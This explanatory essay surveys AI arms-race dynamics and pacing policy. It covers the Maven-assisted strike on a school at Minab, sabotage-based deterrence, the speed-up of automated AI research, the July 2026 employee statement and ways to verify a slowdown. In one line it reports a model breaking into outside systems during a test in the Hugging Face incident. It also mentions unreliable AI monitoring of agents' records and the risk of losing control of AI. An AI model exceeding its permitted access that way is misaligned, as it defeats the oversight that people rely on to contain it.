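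The political scientist James Fearon thinks this fear is exaggerated. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organization RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon argues that nobody could realistically test a disarming strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. The attacker also has almost no margin for error. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 200 launchers, independently of the others, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 percent.

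However, Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders' fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Countries have more to fear from a rival's lead if it looks permanent. A country that is behind in missiles can build more, but it might never catch up with a rival whose AI is improving itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen with AI. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Their disbelief makes war less likely, but it also gives them less reason to prepare for losing control of AI. If they change their minds late, they may start trying to make AI safe and to stop their rival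 at about the same time.

Mistaken fears about a rival's AI are also hard to correct because AI is software. American analysts could eventually count Soviet missiles, but nobody can judge an AI model's capabilities from a photograph. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, point out that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell its military AI from its civilian AI. Without inspections, each side might overestimate its chances in a war, or enter one without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

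The other danger is that people will have less time to decide. Here there is a recent case to examine.

### Maven and the school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, then recommends targets and weapons. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

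That day two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials who worked on it told reporters about a series of failures. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Walls had separated it from the base since about 2017, but American records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, the site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

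The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that checks old intelligence for inconsistencies.

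No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over targets (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications, but nobody has shown that Claude handled this target. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

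People caused the original error by failing to update the data, and former military officials have blamed them rather than AI. But the speed of the campaign made the error harder to catch. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, leaving Central Command with one instead of ten, and none of them reviewed the school. If checking a target takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes one person 25 forty-hour weeks and ten people two and a half. Maven sped up the listing of targets but not this kind of check. Even so, the officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school.

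A newer AI model might not have saved the Minab school either. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested models from eight developers on simulated targeting tasks. Many regularly identified the school as a military objective from satellite images taken as recently as 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*). Anthropic replied that Vals had tested image recognition, not any real operation. The test can't show what happened in February, but it is a good reason not to rely on such models to catch outdated targets.

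If Cooper is right, the Minab strike would have complied with the understanding that Trump and Xi reached nine months later, because humans made the final decision. A more useful rule would specify what those humans must check and how much time they must have. Liao similarly told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

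Minab is weaker evidence that a rival's AI forces a country to hurry. The United States chose when to attack, and the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day created the time pressure. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy might control the timing instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country losing ground might then let machines decide when to launch, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

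The speed may also have helped less than commanders hoped. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thinks they mistook the number of strikes for progress toward winning the war, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian news agency's summary of a *Newsweek* analysis. The summary also reports that Cooper told the Pentagon in July that his forces had largely run out of listed targets. The war was still going on in November.

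### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

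Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop it. Every country is in danger if the builder loses control, and the builder could dominate the others if it keeps control. Rivals could start by covertly interfering with a model's training and go as far as attacking data centers. The researchers think countries are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

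The threat has to be very reliable to work. Let V be the value of dominance to the country that seeks it, K the cost of having the project sabotaged, and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. If giving up the attempt is worth 0, the country is deterred when qK > (1 − q)V, or

q > V/(V + K)

If a state values dominance nine times as much as the project it could lose, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if sabotage would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Nuclear deterrence needs much less certainty because the punishment is far worse. If retaliation would do 99 times as much harm as the prize is worth, a chance of retaliation just above 1 percent is enough.

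Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Mueller notes that a country that fears an attack can harden or hide its data centers, which is the opposite of the openness that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

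Sabotage that fails to deter a project could still delay it. That would leave more time for safety work, unless the victim made up for the delay by taking fewer precautions.

Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, as VOA reported. Even if states can sabotage each other's projects, a country whose own project succeeds still has to keep control of the AI it builds.

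### Whether a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known safety argument for racing in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its AI safe. It could also use the lead to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a team with a larger lead can take more precautions without losing the race.

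But racing also brings the technology forward. The change in the time for safety work is

lead × share of the lead spent on safety − time by which racing brings the technology forward

In these invented examples, racing brings superintelligence forward by six months:

| Lead | Share spent on safety | Change in time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | All | 12 months more |
| 12 months | Half | No change |
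| 12 months | None | 6 months less |
| 4 months | All | 2 months less |

The months gained may be worth more than the months lost because they come at the end, when researchers can study nearly finished systems. But the argument works only if the leading country is willing to slow down. Trump claimed a lead of a year or more and gave it as a reason not to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not attack before the United States finished, and objects that an American monopoly could give power to a dictator at home.

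Bessent wants a lead for a different reason. He says attackers are already using Chinese models, and that American companies at the frontier provide the best defense. This is a reason to have strong defensive tools, but the United States could have them and still test new models more slowly before release if its lead is as long as Trump says.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, doubts that any lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A gap in test scores can't be converted directly into months, so this figure doesn't refute Trump's estimate. But DeepSeek matched o1 in four months. In the example above, racing with a lead that short reduces the time for safety work, even if the leader spends the whole lead on safety.

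Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation, citing environmental standards for cars. The argument is less convincing for AI. Clear rules may attract investment, but a company that must spend six months testing a model will usually release it later. He argues more convincingly that a country without safety rules also endangers itself, because terrorists and hostile governments can use the AI that its companies release.

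Two contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagree about whether a faster AI race would reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in effect that speed is the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up." A faster race without openness would lead to the accidents Brundage fears and leave much of the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

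Vaynman and Volpe propose a way to reduce that uncertainty without inspecting everything. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by using distinct hardware or carrying a watermark that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts. However, the United States would have to give up some of its present methods to comply, because Maven reportedly used Claude, which Anthropic also sells to civilians.

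### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but not racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no public statements from China about beating the United States to superintelligence, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. It quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Many of the people who spread this story work in the technology industry, which benefits from lighter regulation. The clearest official call for such a race also came from the United States, where a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

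The United States has also acted inconsistently. It has allowed the sale of H200 chips to China, which a government convinced that it was in a race for world dominance would be unlikely to do.

The evidence about China has limits. China's draft export controls are a small step toward the secrecy that the paper found missing. Public statements reveal little about secret programs, as the Soviet delegation to Asilomar showed in 1975. A country can also come close to superintelligence without aiming for it, if its companies keep building stronger models for commercial reasons. The evidence is therefore stronger against a Chinese crash program than against a close Chinese competitor. American officials who act on the belief that China has a crash program could start the race they fear, as in the missile gap.

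China has regulated AI for longer than accounts of an AI race suggest, though mostly to address dangers other than losing control of it. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion, and those rules deal largely with political content. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses losing control of AI, but it is guidance rather than law. Neither the rules nor the framework shows how carefully Chinese companies test their strongest models, though the new dialogue with the United States might help to reveal this.

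Some cooperation makes sense whether or not China is racing, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without permission. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way. Unlike those locks, which didn't make bombs more powerful, some safety methods, such as training on people's ratings, also make AI more useful. Tests for dangerous behavior and reports of accidents are therefore the easiest to share, because they help a rival notice a problem without helping it much to build a stronger model.

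## Automated AI research and the 2026 request for means to slow it

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve AI systems, could speed up AI development much more than the races described so far, and it could do so without people hurrying. I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1959, and by 2026 AI companies were measuring early versions of it in their laboratories. That July, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research.

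### Why safety work might speed up less

Suppose AI makes capability research, the work of making models more powerful, five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Five years of capability progress then takes one year, in which safety researchers do two years' worth of work. At the old speeds, they would have done five years' worth before models became that powerful.

Such a gap can arise because AI speeds up only some parts of a job. If a share h of the work still takes as long as before, and AI does the rest almost instantly, the whole job becomes 1/h times as fast. If a fifth of capability research and half of safety research still move at human speed, capability research becomes five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast.

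Safety research may well contain more of this slow work. People have to judge which risks are acceptable, and they can't leave the checking to an AI system they don't yet trust. Trials with human volunteers take weeks or months, and the biology trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks. Laws take longer still, and in a June 2026 essay Amodei worried that early policy measures were already at least a year behind AI. Capability researchers, by contrast, can often have a computer score an experiment as soon as it ends. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI will contribute significantly to safety research, but probably not fast enough for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to accelerate as much as it could.

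In the example, a developer could close the gap by putting two and a half times as many people on safety, provided they can divide the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented safety work rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. That increase would raise the example's two years' worth of safety work to about three and a half. Alternatively, developers could limit capability research to twice its old speed. Five years of progress would then take two and a half years, which is long enough for five years' worth of safety work, and AI would still improve twice as fast as before.

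MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a more extreme case, in which a century's worth of technological progress takes a decade. They expect something like this once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI never improves itself, computing power stops growing and progress in algorithms slows. At ten times the historical speed, the 80 months between the discovery of fission and the attack on Hiroshima would shrink to eight. Biologists took 23 months to go from their 1974 letter to full safety guidelines, and in that time a field moving ten times as fast would make about 19 years' worth of progress. AI could help officials draft rules more quickly, but people would still have to agree on them.

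### What the measurements of 2026 show

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

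These figures measure how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, not how fast research advances. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged part of the increase may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2, they said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one researcher credited the assistant with key insights.

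In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at how long a task OpenAI's agents can finish 80 percent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than popular forecasts and test scores would predict. Naam thinks such data should make people doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The slow growth is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on tidy test questions, but it is weaker evidence that research isn't speeding up, since the agents' success rate on the shorter tasks still doubled in seven months.

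OpenAI has also published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The company uses its own internal code for this test. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the following typical probabilities of the correct token:

| Model | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
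|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, but AI did not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. The comparison also starts from a slow period for pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have nearly the same loss, because OpenAI had made most of its progress in later stages of training. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss.

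METR's study of Anthropic gives a better idea of the overall speed. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

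Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with its own estimate. If AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the speed of the other half, the company's work overall is only 1.85 times as fast.

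Automating research also requires research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that AI can speed up some safety research too. Some OpenAI researchers still say that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close review. The result and their assessment can both be right, because choosing experiments for a set task is easier than deciding which problems deserve a year of work.

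### What could slow the process

Experiments need chips, and a thousand AI researchers sharing a data center may spend much of their time waiting. Suppose experiments take up 40 percent of a project's time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only two and a half times as fast. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the time they took, the project would be five times as fast. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so progress might continue to accelerate without more chips.

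Other limits are harder to calculate. As AI takes over the easy tasks, the tasks it can't do make up more of the remaining work. Models might also improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, without becoming much better at work that has no clear correct answer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's AI tools as the beginning of a self-improvement loop, while others compare them to spreadsheets replacing paper.

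METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Neither side of the debate can yet rule out the other's view. The employees who signed the July statement didn't claim to know how large the acceleration would be.

### The statement of July 2026

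*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

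The people who made the 2026 request wanted a means of slowing automated AI research, but they did not say that anyone should use it yet. News reports often missed this distinction. Gold's report for CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented the request as a demand to slow AI development. A 2024 proposal was stricter. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an international group of scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

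The statement's website listed 1,171 signers, and Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 in August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced an early breakdown based on staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

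The signers were a small minority of the staff, and about half of those counted worked at one company. But they included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who know more than most people about how quickly AI is improving.

Their expectations differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate to slow the race. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, also quotes Ball as saying that the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary, and that the slower speed would still be much faster than today's. This resembles the invented example above, in which capability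 research slows from five times to twice its old speed.

OpenAI said that the world would at some point need to pace AI if the acceleration became too great, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the statement. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

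Some people thought the request was too modest. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, argued that the danger was already great enough for a company to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause and reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their past promises to stop if they could not make their models safe.

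Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, gave a practical reason to prepare. Slow human work used to leave months between new models, which gave people time to test the models, strengthen defenses and invent new safety methods. If automation removes these gaps, companies will have to create them on purpose. Hammond's forecast is less convincing than this argument. He extrapolated from past release dates to predict a new frontier model almost every day by January 2027, though he suspected that most would stay private. OpenAI's two main releases that autumn were 75 days apart.

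### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

In September several industry leaders went further than the statement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." According to Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, and his posts drew more than 100 million views.

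Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to what employees have. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* connects the leaders' sudden agreement with Coxon's resignation. Coxon probably drew public attention to the subject, but Pachocki had already made his appeal, and Amodei had signed the statement in July.

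Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Hammond therefore proposed an industry group with narrow exemptions from that law. Its members could share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond put off the question of China because he thought American companies had to solve the problem among themselves first.

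The US government offered a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord with four layers of safety checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes these as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the four limits how fast a company may improve its models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding," and the companies had already taken or promised some of its measures.

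Meanwhile, Anthropic continued at about twice its earlier speed. As thezvi notes, its share-offering document says that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." Amodei can answer that he asked everyone to slow down and that stopping alone might achieve little. But the sentence also shows investors that they should not expect Anthropic to slow down first.

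### Congress and the unreleased models

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe bills in Congress that would make AI companies disclose more about the models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to regularly send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

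Such reports would help officials see how close companies are to automating their research, but reporting alone does not limit how fast capabilities grow. If Congress passed a stronger law and its measures took 18 months to start, Anthropic, at its present speed, would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

Rules that covered only public releases would leave much of the danger unaddressed. According to Fist and Khan, AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress accelerates, the same delay would put a company's internal models much further ahead of public ones, which could give that company great power. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, and a model can break into outside systems during a test, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

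### Doubts about a slowdown

Fist and Khan take the risks of automated research seriously but are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They worry that frightened politicians will pass bad rules, such as a proposed ban on new AI data centers, which would also block useful applications of AI. They would rather agree in advance on which kinds of automated research are dangerous. If a company's research reached that point, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research and practical uses of existing models.

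Fist and Khan's worry about bad rules is also an argument for preparing early, since politicians are more likely to choose a crude ban if a crisis comes and nobody has designed anything better. One weakness of their plan is that they also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which, as one reader objected, seems to require more of the research they want to redirect.

The Chinese government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook." It had some reason to distrust Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. The charge fits the July statement less well, because the signers described every country as under pressure to race and asked for an international effort. But they asked the US government to support that effort, and Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to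 stay ahead of China. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had already discussed the same objection, that people who care about safety may mostly slow down their own country and leave the technology to others.

A slowdown could also let the leading companies keep their lead, depending on what the rule limits. If every company may improve its models only at a certain speed, the leader stays ahead. Pachocki instead proposes a common limit on how capable a model may become, which developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The leader would reach that limit first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures as a step toward coordinating on pacing. Microsoft's newest published base model has a higher loss than OpenAI's best, so his support is easier to explain if he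 expects a common limit to help companies that are behind.

### How to verify a slowdown

John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. Companies and governments therefore need something they can measure. Pachocki suggests pretraining loss, which has an advantage over computing power because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. Microsoft showed that two companies can compare their losses by testing its own model on OpenAI's data and reporting a loss of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

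However, a limit on loss alone would have missed almost all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when models learned to reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges this and proposes using other measurements too. Companies also train on different data, and nobody knows how low the loss can go, so the same small drop may mean a larger gain in ability later.

Someone also has to check that the published numbers cover every model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who co-wrote a September paper on automated AI research with Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, said of AI companies that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's view that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case were very unreliable. Anthropic's permanent evaluators could notice a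 secret training run sooner than visiting evaluators could. But little of what they learn may reach the public or a rival if Anthropic redacts their findings as heavily as it redacted METR's.

Checking another country is harder, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its AI companies. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up the development of verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can confirm that both are keeping an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing themselves only if they can detect a cheater quickly, which suggests that verification must also be quick. If automated research runs five times as fast as today's research, a project that stays hidden for three months will make as much progress as one now makes in fifteen.
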